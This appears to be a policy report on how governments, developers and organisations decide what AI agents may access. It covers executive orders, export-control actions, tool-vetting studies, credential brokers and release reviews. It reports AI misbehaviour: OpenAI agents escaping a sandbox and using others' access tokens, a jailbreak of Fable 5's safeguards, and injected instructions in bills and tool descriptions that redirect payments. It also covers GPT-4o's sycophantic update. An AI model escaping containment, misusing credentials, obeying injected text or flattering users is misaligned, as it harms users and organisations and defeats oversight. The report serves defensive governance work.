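Dots, for example, greatly extended what an existing model could reach, but OpenAI has to update the report only if it concludes that the change materially raises the risk of a disaster. The risk of a dot emptying one user's bank account would not require an update.

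OpenAI separately considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will treat an update as unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. The first exception can apply even when a model's access has changed, since a model that gains an email account may have the same capabilities as before.

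Coverage of internal use is also narrow. OpenAI applies the framework to internal models "in some cases", which it doesn't define, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. In the same document, it says that it runs models in sandboxes with restricted outbound connections by default. Two months later, its agents got out of a restricted environment through the package service. A reader of the framework in May would have learned that OpenAI restricted its models' connections, but an outsider can find exploitable flaws in such restrictions only by testing them.

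### Government testers

Two government bodies do most of this testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. The UK AI Security Institute was set up after the first AI safety summit in 2023. Neither can stop a release, and in both countries developers hand over their models by agreement.

The first US agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they didn't provide for public reporting on the tests and left out other leading developers. Google, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements in May 2026, and the two older ones were updated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

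NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their security because of evaluations that CAISI ran with the UK institute. Government testers can also produce evidence about what access to allow, though developers are free to ignore it. For example, the UK institute's tests of Astra with an open internet connection are more useful for deciding whether to allow such a connection than a score for hacking ability.

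### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which ones are "covered frontier models". By the same deadline, officials had to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together.

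The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, and the public may have to wait longer. Within days, OpenAI said it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

The order deals with when a model is released and who gets it first. A developer could complete the full review, release the model, and connect it to customers' bank accounts a month later without doing anything more under the order. The order covers models based only on their cyber ability, so an agent that is poor at hacking would not be covered even if it controlled a company's payments. This omission is understandable in an order about national security, but even with full participation, the order would not affect most decisions about what AI systems can access.

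The Congressional Research Service also notes that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order provided no new money, so it is unclear what resources the agencies will have for testing.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing.

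Three days later, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, the directive withdrew a product used by hundreds of millions of people because it gave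 help that was easily available from other models.

The government did not publish the directive, its reasons or its legal basis, so outsiders had to rely mostly on the account of Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the problem. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never to bar all foreigners everywhere from a product.

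On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company also promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their research. Anthropic describes these promises partly as a continuation of earlier work, but they resemble the conditions of a licence, and the company announced them on the day the government lifted the ban.

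The directive restricted who could use the models and did not address what the models could access. It would have stopped a Canadian from asking Fable 5 to proofread a letter while still allowing an American to connect it to a live company network. Because it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, it is also one of the few government measures to affect internal use, though it did not change the model's permissions inside the company.

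### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

Less than two weeks after the directive, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

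Accounts differ on whether the government then approved each customer or only learned who they were, which would give it much less power. The Information reported that Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had told the government which partners were participating. The memo is probably the better guide, because Altman was telling employees how the process would work, whereas the public announcement also had to be acceptable to the White House.

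OpenAI complied but objected to making this process the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. It said cooperating was the quickest route to a wide release. CAISI ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and the public launch followed on 9 July.

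The White House disputed this description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in a statement carried by Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. The official said the June order ruled out any mandatory licence.

Trump's order states only that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance. It leaves agencies' other legal powers unchanged, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls, and did so ten days after he signed the order.

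OpenAI called its arrangement voluntary, unlike Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026), and no known order compelled it. But its main rival had just lost two models overnight, and the testers OpenAI had to satisfy worked for the department that had apparently removed them. If OpenAI refused, it risked the same treatment. The request therefore had much of the force of an order, without the written reasons or right of appeal that a proper licensing law would normally provide.

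The arrangement soon spread to the companies' programmes for cyber defenders. On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration was deciding who could use restricted models from both companies. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), which relayed the report, the government had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, though the White House still called participation voluntary. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing a "de facto" licensing system.

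All of this determined who could use the models. The approved partners got GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's API and its coding agent, Codex, both of which let customers connect a model to tools. A partner could run the model in a sandbox or give it administrator credentials, and the reported arrangement did not distinguish between the two.

### Which government tests first

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US officials had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to a Politico report relayed by Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

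Having the US review models first makes some sense. If a model can break into widely used software, whoever tests it first learns about the flaws first, and a government would want its own systems patched before other testers find them. Every additional tester is also another organisation from which somebody could steal the model or the findings. But the two institutes had worked together for years, and the UK institute had produced some of the best public evidence on how models behave with an internet connection. If it has to wait for the US review and the launch date stays the same, it has less time to test, and the developer may learn of a problem too late to change the release.

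On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so developers could again give the institute models before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a softer stance on international safety work. It also reported that two days earlier Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This requirement would bring the federal government closer to the reporting duties in the EU and California and, like those duties, would leave access decisions with the developer.

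### Rules that few people have read

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. It announced this on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It then previewed the framework to selected technology companies.

More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the secret AI review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, sets out their main objection, that secrecy entrenches the largest developers. Smaller and open-source companies were mostly left out of the preview. A large developer that knows the criteria can design its tests and schedule its launch around them, while a small one has to guess and may learn that it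 guessed wrong only when the government objects. The harm could be greatest for open-source developers, who can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

The White House has not published a detailed defence of classifying the benchmarking process, but its order suggests good reasons for doing so. If the government published its cyber tests, developers could train models to pass them, and the scores would mean little. The tests might also reveal which attacks worry US agencies most, or point to unfixed flaws. Developers need confidentiality too, because they may have to show the government unreleased models and details of their safeguards. The Congressional Research Service warns that a federal store of such information could attract attackers.

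These are strong reasons to keep the test questions, the results and the details of unpatched flaws secret, but not the procedure. Developers need to know which kinds of model are covered, how long the review takes, who decides, and how to challenge a mistake, and none of this would help an attacker much. The procedure can be made public without the rest, since the order already names the official who designates covered models and gives the maximum length of the review. OpenAI similarly publishes its capability thresholds but withholds the full text of its Safeguards Reports.

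Publication would let a small company find out whether the rules apply to it before it spends money on a launch. Large companies would still have some advantages, such as being able to send experts to Washington for weeks, as OpenAI did.

The framework had not been published in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* covered the dispute. On 13 October Conner wrote that the administration had still not released it, leaving it unclear which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

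### Who should have the last word

The best argument for government approval is that the developer profits from a release while other people bear much of the damage if it goes wrong. A company that decides for itself is likely to accept more risk than those people would. Governments also know things that developers don't, such as which infrastructure is vulnerable and what hostile states are planning. They can arrange for organisations to fix flaws before the release of a model that can exploit them. Even Anthropic said in its protest against the June directive that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

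The directive also shows how approval can go wrong. Officials acted within days of the launch on evidence they didn't publish, and cyber defenders lost their tools along with everyone else. The administration was not neutral, either. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, so some observers suspected that the administration was targeting the company. The government is also a customer, since a presidential memorandum of 5 June directed agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. An administration that wants a model for itself, or is in a dispute with the company that makes it, has reasons unrelated to safety to approve or block it.

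Governments can avoid these problems by letting the developer decide and requiring it to disclose its reasoning. The developer knows its system best and can change a permission within hours. This matters because access involves more decisions than any ministry could review, including changes as small as a new send button in an email connector. Disclosure lets customers, researchers and courts judge the developer's reasoning, and a regulator can punish false statements.

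Disclosure works only if somebody can act on it in time. People outside OpenAI can't tell from a published framework whether a sandbox is secure, and reading about the risk doesn't protect the owner of a system that an agent breaks into. The small fines in California and New York make this problem worse. Disclosure is therefore a reasonable basis for decisions whose worst outcome is a misdirected email, but a poor basis for giving internet access to a model that can break into hardened software.

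An independent licensing body, working roughly as medicines regulators do, would aim to take the decision away from both the seller and politicians. The law would set the criteria, and the body would have its own technical staff, apply the same standard to every developer and give written reasons that a company could challenge in court. Anthropic called for something close to this when Fable 5 returned, asking for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers and a durable, transparent process. Congress could also start with less than licensing. The Congressional Research Service describes a choice between continued voluntary engagement and federal requirements to test certain models before release, and notes one bill that would mandate such evaluations.

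Licensing has serious drawbacks. A new agency would have to compete with AI companies for the same experts, and might come to depend on those companies for information. Large developers could handle the paperwork more easily than small ones, so licensing might favour them even if all the rules were public. A slow review would also delay useful models, including those that defenders need.

Licensing is easier to justify for a small number of models, such as those that reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity. The licence should also specify which tools and systems the model may access. For example, it could permit the model to run code in a sandbox but require a new review before the developer gives it open internet access or administrator credentials, including for use inside the company. OpenAI's decision to restart its cyber tests on 7 July would then have needed the consent of someone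 with no stake in the experiment, which a licence covering only release would not have required.

Weaker models don't justify that effort, but the EU could make its duty to update a report more useful for them. It could require developers to publish a short assessment before giving an existing model a new privileged channel, such as the right to make payments, even if no catastrophe is plausible. The assessment could state how often the model exceeded its authority in tests and which limits apply by default. A company's administrator would then have some evidence to consult before switching the feature on.

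## How deploying organisations approve tools and permissions

When a developer releases an agent that can make payments, a bank still has to decide whether to connect the agent to its payment system. The developer tested the agent mostly on simulated companies and doesn't know which of the bank's databases hold client records, whether the bank's payment software catches duplicates, or who would notice an odd transfer. The bank also has to answer to its clients and regulators if something goes wrong. Hospitals face the same decision about patient records, and ministries face it about benefit payments.

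*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a method for making this decision. The organisation lists what it would need to run the agent safely and checks how much of this it already has before deciding.

### A bank that is not ready

Cuneo and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional banking group that has a US bank and an EU bank. The group wants an assistant that explains accounts, reviews bills and arranges payments that clients approve. The example is useful because it follows a request all the way to a decision. However, the group's systems and gaps are also invented, and nobody has yet tested whether the method improves real decisions.

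The bank first defines what the assistant is for. If a client asks for help with an electricity bill, the assistant must explain the bill correctly and, if the client goes ahead, make the payment the client approved. The bank excludes credit decisions and investment trading. It then lists its legal duties and the main ways the service could fail. For example, instructions hidden in a bill might divert a payment, or a retry after a lost connection might pay the same bill twice.

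Each risk requires tests before release, technical controls during use, and records. For payments, the bank needs to test whether anyone can alter a payment after the client has approved it. It also needs a payment service that checks the approval independently of the agent, and a record that links the proposal, the approval and the completed transaction. The bank then rates the tests, controls and records it has in place.

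| What the assistant needs | What the bank has | Who must close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, account data and payment services | Sufficient for existing banking, not yet demonstrated for the assistant | Architecture and security |
| Tests of the agent, including attacks, privacy and payments | Absent | Evaluation and security |
| Limits on what the agent can access and pay | Absent | Engineering, security and payments |
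| Logs and transaction records | Partially sufficient | Observability and evidence |
| Hosting, recovery and suppliers | Not yet demonstrated | Platform and operations |

The first row is the easiest to get wrong because the bank's payment service already works, so connecting the assistant may look like a small step. The service has only been used through the bank's existing channels, and nobody has checked how it behaves when an agent acts for the client.

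The bank also requires the client to check and approve each payment in the bank's own interface. Each approval covers one account, payee, amount, currency and date, and it expires. The bank's existing transaction limits still apply. Suppose a client approves $80 for the electricity company and a forged bill then leads the agent to change the payee. The payment service rejects the payment because the details no longer match the approval, and the agent has no credential that would let it bypass this check. If the connection drops after a payment has gone through, the bank must find out what happened before anyone tries again. If the payment control fails, new payments stop.

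These limits depend on the client, rather than the model, to recognise a fraud, and the client might trust the assistant's summary of a forged bill and approve the fraudster as a payee from the start. A fixed list of permitted payees, which the method also provides for, would give better protection.

The bank authorises engineering and evaluation, but not deployment. Before releasing the assistant, it must close the gaps, find the value and the remaining risk acceptable, and confirm that each of the two banks may legally offer the service. The assistant could then read account data and prepare payments by itself, but the client would have to approve every payment. Cuneo and colleagues call this level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. At level 3, the agent could carry out a defined class of actions without approval for each one.

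This middle option is sensible because a bank that could only approve or refuse would have to decide before it had any evidence. But the tests must use the real connections to the bank's systems, and a test can do real damage, as Anthropic and OpenAI found in July. The bank therefore also has to decide what the assistant may access while staff are testing it.

Cuneo and colleagues give every gap an owner, but they identify the final decision-maker only as the "deployment authority". A real bank would have to name someone, preferably not the service owner who wants the launch, and would need a lot of staff time. A small firm that wants to switch on a calendar connector won't work through fifteen groups of tests, controls and records, so it depends much more on whether someone has already vetted the connector.

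### Vetting a tool before anyone uses it

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside software. Many MCP servers, the programs that provide these tools, run on the user's machine with all the user's privileges, so a malicious one could read any file the user can.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested how well software can vet such tools, using eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants of real open-source tools. The malicious variants kept the original descriptions and still did their advertised job. One converted PDF files but also sent their contents to a remote server.

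The vetting software could reject a tool or admit it with restrictions, with a warning, or freely. It applied a fixed set of logical rules to four kinds of evidence, adding one kind at a time.

| Evidence available | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 | 5 |
| Plus a trace of the tool's requests to the operating system | 5 | 0 |
| Plus a trial run with mock services | 6 | 0 |
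| Plus the source code | 7 | 2 |

Given only descriptions, the software did no better than chance. It did best overall with the trial run, classifying 14 of the 16 tools correctly. Reading the source code exposed one more malicious tool, but it also led the software to reject two harmless ones. One was a terminal controller, which has to run commands to work.

These figures are rough because there were so few tools. The 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 16 is 62% to 98%, and several of the malicious tools were variants of the same program.

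The accuracy figure understates the importance of restricted admission. After the trial run, the software restricted all eight harmless tools, and it gave restrictions or a warning to the two malicious tools it failed to reject. An administrator could not have distinguished these malicious tools from the harmless ones by the verdict alone, so the vetting protects an organisation only as well as the restrictions do.

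Vetting each tool separately also misses dangerous combinations. Ravindran and Deochake describe a database tool and a tool for updating GitHub projects, each harmless on its own and fit for approval. An agent that uses the first and then the second could publish confidential records. ToolGuardian, the software they tested, can block this while the agent is running. A version without the rules about combinations wrongly allowed four of eight multi-step workflows.

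*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) limits what a tool can reach, whether or not the tool is malicious. It borrows from Android, where an app declares the permissions it needs. Each MCP server comes with a list of the kinds of access it requires, such as reading files or using the network. The user then specifies the details, such as which folder or web address, and the server runs in an isolated container that blocks all other access.

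The researchers had AI models draft these lists for 296 popular servers. They report an accuracy of 80.9%, but this is based on only 21 replies. They sent drafts to the developers of 96 servers, and 71 never answered. Of the rest, 17 accepted the draft, four rejected it, and four were still discussing it and weren't counted. Two of the researchers also wrote lists by hand for 48 servers, which provides a better check. The AI drafts matched 28 of these exactly. Most of the differences were permissions that the draft had left out, which would probably break a feature but wouldn't expose anything.

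The broad permission categories give little protection by themselves. By the AI's assessment, 83% of the servers needed outgoing network access and 74% needed to read files, so at least 57% needed both. A server with both permissions could copy a file and send it over the network. Protection therefore depends on how narrowly the user sets each permission, and the user may be tempted to grant access to the whole disk.

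The researchers also analysed 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound could stop the attacks from eight servers, some of the attacks from another, and none from the remaining five. It blocked a fake Google Maps server from contacting an attacker's address because the container allowed connections only to Google's. It failed against a server that told the time but whose description included an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different tool, because no server exceeded its permissions. The fictional bank's list of permitted payees would have stopped that attack, which is a good reason for an organisation to limit what an agent may do with a tool as well as what the tool can reach.

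### What the app directories check

Most organisations won't run tests like these and will choose tools from the directories that Anthropic and OpenAI maintain. When a developer submits a connector, Anthropic automatically scans it for compliance with its policy and by default lists it with a "Community" label. Anthropic may then choose connectors that seem highly useful and review them more closely, with reviewers trying out each tool. Those that pass get a "Verified" label.

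Anthropic therefore chooses connectors for closer review by how useful they are rather than by how much damage they could do. An obscure connector that can delete a company's files might never get that review. Once a user connects a Community connector, its tools have the same access as those in a Verified one. Anthropic states that verification is not a security audit and that developers can change their tools afterwards.

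Anthropic rejects any tool that can both read and write, so developers have to offer the two functions separately and administrators can allow one without the other. Developers must also label each tool as read-only or destructive, and Claude can use the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. If a tool that deletes files is labelled read-only, Claude might run it without asking the user. Anthropic's directory policy also bans hidden instructions and software that evades Claude's safeguards.

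OpenAI's directory lists plugins, which are packages that can combine tools with written instructions. *Plugins* sets similar rules, requiring developers to verify their identity, justify every label, request only the data a tool needs and supply a demo account for testing. In the forum post *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, one developer quoted a rejection that suggests OpenAI does turn plugins down over labels.

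A demo account shows the reviewer how a tool behaves during the review, but the tool usually runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer could later change it or make it behave differently for other customers. OpenAI lets eligible changes to a published plugin's server go live once they pass automated checks. This is practical for fixing bugs, but staff may end up using a tool that differs from the one their administrator approved. Anthropic can remove a connector at any time, but this helps only after somebody has noticed a problem.

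Anthropic's and OpenAI's directories both exclude software that transfers money or cryptocurrency, although Anthropic can make exceptions in writing. This is the clearest access rule that either company applies to outside developers, and reviewers can enforce it without judging how reliable the model is. But the rule applies only to the directories. Anyone with a connector's address can add it to Claude as a "Custom" connector, which Anthropic doesn't review. OpenAI likewise tells developers of private tools to use a custom connection instead of submitting them. A bank that built a payment tool for its own assistant would take this route, so directories often haven't checked the tools closest to an organisation's most sensitive systems.

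OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* states that the company's "Verified" badge does not replace an organisation's own privacy, security or vendor review. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes separate settings for who may use a connected app and for when ChatGPT must ask first. Administrators also control plugin installation separately from access to the apps inside a plugin. They can therefore approve a sales plugin for everyone but let only the sales team connect its customer database, at least on the Enterprise and Edu plans, which allow different access for different roles.

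### Approval in the public sector

Governments have written some of the most explicit rules for their own use of AI tools. The strictest is the WA Government's *ADR 011* (2025), a proposed decision from Western Australia dated July 2025. It would require approval in advance for any AI tool that handles government data or produces official work. Even an approved tool would have no access to:

- live credentials or secrets
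- privileged system accounts
- sensitive data stores
- privileged parts of the network
- administrative interfaces

The tools would run in isolation from internal systems and databases, and a qualified person would have to review all their output before anyone used it.

An auditor can check such a list without knowing anything about the model, and a tool can't leak a password it was never given. But the proposal also covers customer service chatbots and workflow automation, which can do little without internal records. Taken literally, it would probably rule out an assistant that reads staff email. It has no procedure for exceptions, so agencies that want such an assistant would have to ignore the rule or do without one.

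The UK government's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026) is a reference model that sets requirements according to risk. Its four tiers range from internal searches (R1), through drafting assistants (R2) and triage of benefit claims (R3), to decisions with legal or safety consequences (R4). A service goes through a pilot, two stages of limited use and full operation, with a decision at the end of each stage. An R3 service, for example, must complete at least 92% of test tasks correctly, and its accuracy may differ by no more than five percentage points between protected groups.

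A named official, the senior responsible owner, is accountable for the decision to go live. Some low-risk uses follow pre-approved patterns and need no special board review. All other uses, including all R3 and R4 services, also need approval from the department's assurance board.

The tiers are weak because they depend mainly on what a service is for and whom it affects, and hardly at all on what it can access. A drafting assistant is a standard example of R2. With an administrator's credentials, it could do far more damage than most R3 services, but the tier definitions would not clearly put it in a higher tier. The model also lists five kinds of update that require new checks. Adding a tool is not one of them, though a careful team might treat it as a configuration change.

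US federal information systems need an authorisation to operate before they go live, a requirement that predates AI agents. Under NIST's Risk Management Framework, staff document the system's security controls, assessors test them, and the team lists the weaknesses it still has to fix. A senior official, the authorising official, then signs the decision and accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. The official can also refuse authorisation, attach conditions or set an end date. A representative can do much of the preparation, but the official must sign the decision.

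This procedure suits access decisions quite well because it applies to a whole system within a defined boundary, including its connections to other systems. An agency that wants to connect an agent to its payroll system has to consider the effect on that system, however safe the model is. The procedure works less well for software that changes often. If a supplier replaces the model in June, the tests that assessors ran in April may be a poor guide to how the agent will use the same permissions.

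The British and American procedures both end with a decision by a named person, who has good reason to ask hard questions but may also find it safest to refuse everything new. The UK government says the most common failure it sees in departments is not deploying at all, because nobody is sure what would be good enough. Clear limits on access could help, since an official can more easily approve an assistant that reads one folder than one that reads everything.

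### What approval in advance cannot settle

Even a careful official makes the decision before the agent has read or written anything. Li and colleagues show when this is a problem, using a hypothetical mail add-on that is safe or harmful depending on its written instructions.

They start with a strict definition of a leak. Imagine running the agent twice in the same situation, changing only a secret that it can see, such as a password. If the emails it sends tend to differ, someone who reads them could learn something about the password. The add-on is safe if

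d(emails with secret s₀, emails with secret s₁) ≤ δ

for every pair of secrets and every situation an attacker could create. Here d measures how far apart the two probability distributions of emails are, and δ is the largest difference the organisation will tolerate. A reviewer can try some situations but never all of them, and a finite number of trials can't prove that the condition holds.

Under their theorem, a reviewer who can't tell the leaking version from the safe one has to keep the checks on outgoing mail for both, as long as an attacker can create a situation in which the leaking version breaks the condition. Reading the instructions would certainly catch crude attacks, and here it would show that one version tells the model to copy a password. But Li and colleagues point out that an attacker can reword the instructions to change their effect without the reviewer's method detecting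 it, and that a reviewer who relies on the instructions is judging the attacker's tool by the attacker's own text. The theorem doesn't establish how often this defeats a careful reviewer in practice. Ravindran and Deochake's results suggest that it is a real problem, because the descriptions of their tools revealed almost nothing and one malicious tool was not rejected even when the software had its source code.

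A tool can also do harm when nobody designed it to. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) explains that a skill, a reusable set of instructions for an agent, doesn't determine which tools the agent will use. The model chooses while it works, so the same skill can lead to different actions depending on the task, the model and whatever else the agent has read. For example, an administrator might approve an email tool that the agent uses to send invoices to the right customers. The agent could use the same approved tool to send an invoice, with the customer's bank details, to an address that a stranger planted in the thread.

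Li and colleagues therefore add a check just before each tool runs, when the software can compare the recipient and the text with what the user asked for. They tested it on eight sets of security tasks with three families of models. The check had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14, while the agents' success at ordinary tasks fell by at most three percentage points. These results are good evidence that late checks work, but the guarantee from the researchers' proofs doesn't cover the version they tested, which could restore some calls that the proven version would have blocked.

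### Accounts and credentials acquired after approval

An agent can also gain access that did not exist when the organisation reviewed its permissions. An agent allowed to rent a server or register for an online service may obtain a new machine, account or password. Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that approving a purchase doesn't settle whether the agent should be able to use what it bought.

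In one of their examples, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on one read-only cloud computer. The price, supplier and delivery are correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. The payment passes every check, yet the agent now has far more power than anyone intended. A spending limit also can't stop an agent from opening four free accounts when it should have one. If the agent returns a purchase and gets a refund, the password that came with it may still work.

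Zhu and Wang propose quarantining any new credential the agent acquires. A separate program, called a broker, receives the credential, checks with the provider what it allows, and compares that, together with everything the agent already holds, against the agent's limits. Only then can the agent use the credential, and only through the broker, so it never sees the credential itself. In their tests, the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang wrote these cases themselves, so the results show that the design does what they intended, but not that it would catch every unsafe sequence.

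The design also assumes that everything the agent acquires passes through the broker, which is reasonable for a purchase from a known cloud provider. A broker would not have helped in May, when OpenAI's agents found other people's access tokens on the web and used them on Hugging Face. No one sold or issued those tokens to the agents, so there was no transaction to intercept. To prevent this misuse, OpenAI would have had to limit which sites the agents could reach or what they could send there.

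### What approval in advance can still do

Li and colleagues' theorem limits when a reviewer can safely remove checks, but the reviewer can still refuse any tool or permission. If an agent has no way to send email, it sends none whatever the secret is, so the difference d is zero and the condition holds in every situation. The reviewer then only has to confirm that the agent has no way to send email, including through another tool, and doesn't have to predict what the agent will read or how the model will respond.

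An organisation can therefore rule out whole classes of access with much more confidence than it can approve them. Western Australia's proposal rules out access to passwords and administrative interfaces. An organisation can also rule out combinations, for instance by never letting the agent that reads its customer database post to outside services. It can prevent an agent from gaining some kinds of access later, too. As Zhu and Wang note, Amazon's cloud service separates permission to start a machine from permission to give that machine a particular role, so a company can let an agent do the first without the second.

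An organisation that refuses access also loses whatever the access was for. A hospital can't get summaries of patient records from an assistant that isn't allowed to read them. When the work requires access, the organisation can still limit the damage through what it approves in advance. The hospital could let the assistant read the records of one ward but change nothing, and the bank could fix the payees and the largest payment. Either could also require the agent to stop if the checks on its actions fail, as the fictional bank does for payments.

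Every approval should also have an end date. Staff quickly notice when an assistant lacks access it needs, but nobody is likely to notice when it keeps access it no longer uses. If the permission expires after six months, somebody has to ask for it again and explain what it is for.

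## How access review differs from product-release and content-policy review

Technology companies had launch reviews and content rules long before they had agents that could send email. A team that gives an email assistant the ability to send messages may therefore take the change to engineers who check that the service stays up, or to policy staff who decide what the model may write. Both groups can do their jobs well without anyone deciding whether the assistant should have that ability.

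### Release review

In a release review, staff check that a product is ready for its users and that the company can withdraw it if something breaks. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes how these reviews work there. Google counts any new code that changes an application in a way outsiders can see as a launch, and has sometimes had 70 launches in a week. In 2004 it set up a small full-time team, the Launch Coordination Engineers, who audit launches and sign off on those they consider safe.

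The engineers work from a checklist. The original version of Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, covers topics such as servers, expected traffic and what happens when a machine fails. In later versions, the answers lead to tasks. If a service stores data, the team must set up backups, and if users could abuse it, the team must limit how much they can use it. Google wants a good reason for every question, ideally a past launch disaster. At one point, adding a question required a vice-president's approval.

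A list built from past disasters helps prevent repeats, but it is less useful for a new kind of product. Google had this problem with Android. Its engineers could fix a fault in Gmail within hours or days by sending new code to people's browsers. They couldn't do the same for software on phones, so they brought in mobile specialists and worked out new questions. An agent that sends email needs new questions for a similar reason, because fixing the agent doesn't undo the emails it has already sent.

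Google releases most changes gradually. A new program might run on a few machines in one data centre, then on all the machines there, then worldwide, with engineers watching it at each step. If it crashes or malfunctions, the tools automatically roll it back to the previous version. Engineers can also put a feature behind a switch, offer it to 1% to 10% of users, and turn it off without affecting anything else.

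Automatic rollback works only for faults that a computer can detect. If an assistant sends a confidential contract to the wrong person, nothing crashes and the mail server records a successful delivery, so the launch looks healthy until somebody complains.

Google also has a fast path for low-risk launches, which made up 30% of its reviews by 2008. One example of a low-risk launch is a feature that needs no new server programs and increases traffic by less than 10%. Giving an existing email connector permission to send messages could meet both conditions. Google's rule is about reliability, and a company would normally have other staff review security. But the amount of new code and traffic is a poor guide to how much more an agent can do.

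Australian federal agencies have broader rules for putting AI systems into use. They must roll a system out in phases and verify that it is ready, which typically means testing the code, model, data and related components together. Change management rules also require them to assess, approve and record each change before it takes effect. As part of this, they must work out what happens if a supplier's model updates itself and whether they can turn such updates off.

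An agency that follows these rules carefully would probably notice a new tool, because a tool is a component and adding it is a change. The agency must still judge how much the new permission matters. A change record can show that somebody approved an email tool even if nobody considered what a stranger could make the AI system do by emailing it.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI went through all the usual steps of a release review and still launched a bad update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company ran automated tests and safety tests, had experienced staff try the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions. The automated tests mostly looked good and the users liked the update. OpenAI launched it even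 though some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off.

The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause this, including training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company's A/B tests also used such ratings, so the fault that the review needed to find was likely to improve the model's results.

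OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy, but no test before the launch measured it. The tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The rollback fixed ChatGPT, but it couldn't reverse anything people had done over the weekend on the model's advice. If the model had also been sending emails for them, those emails would have stayed in recipients' inboxes.

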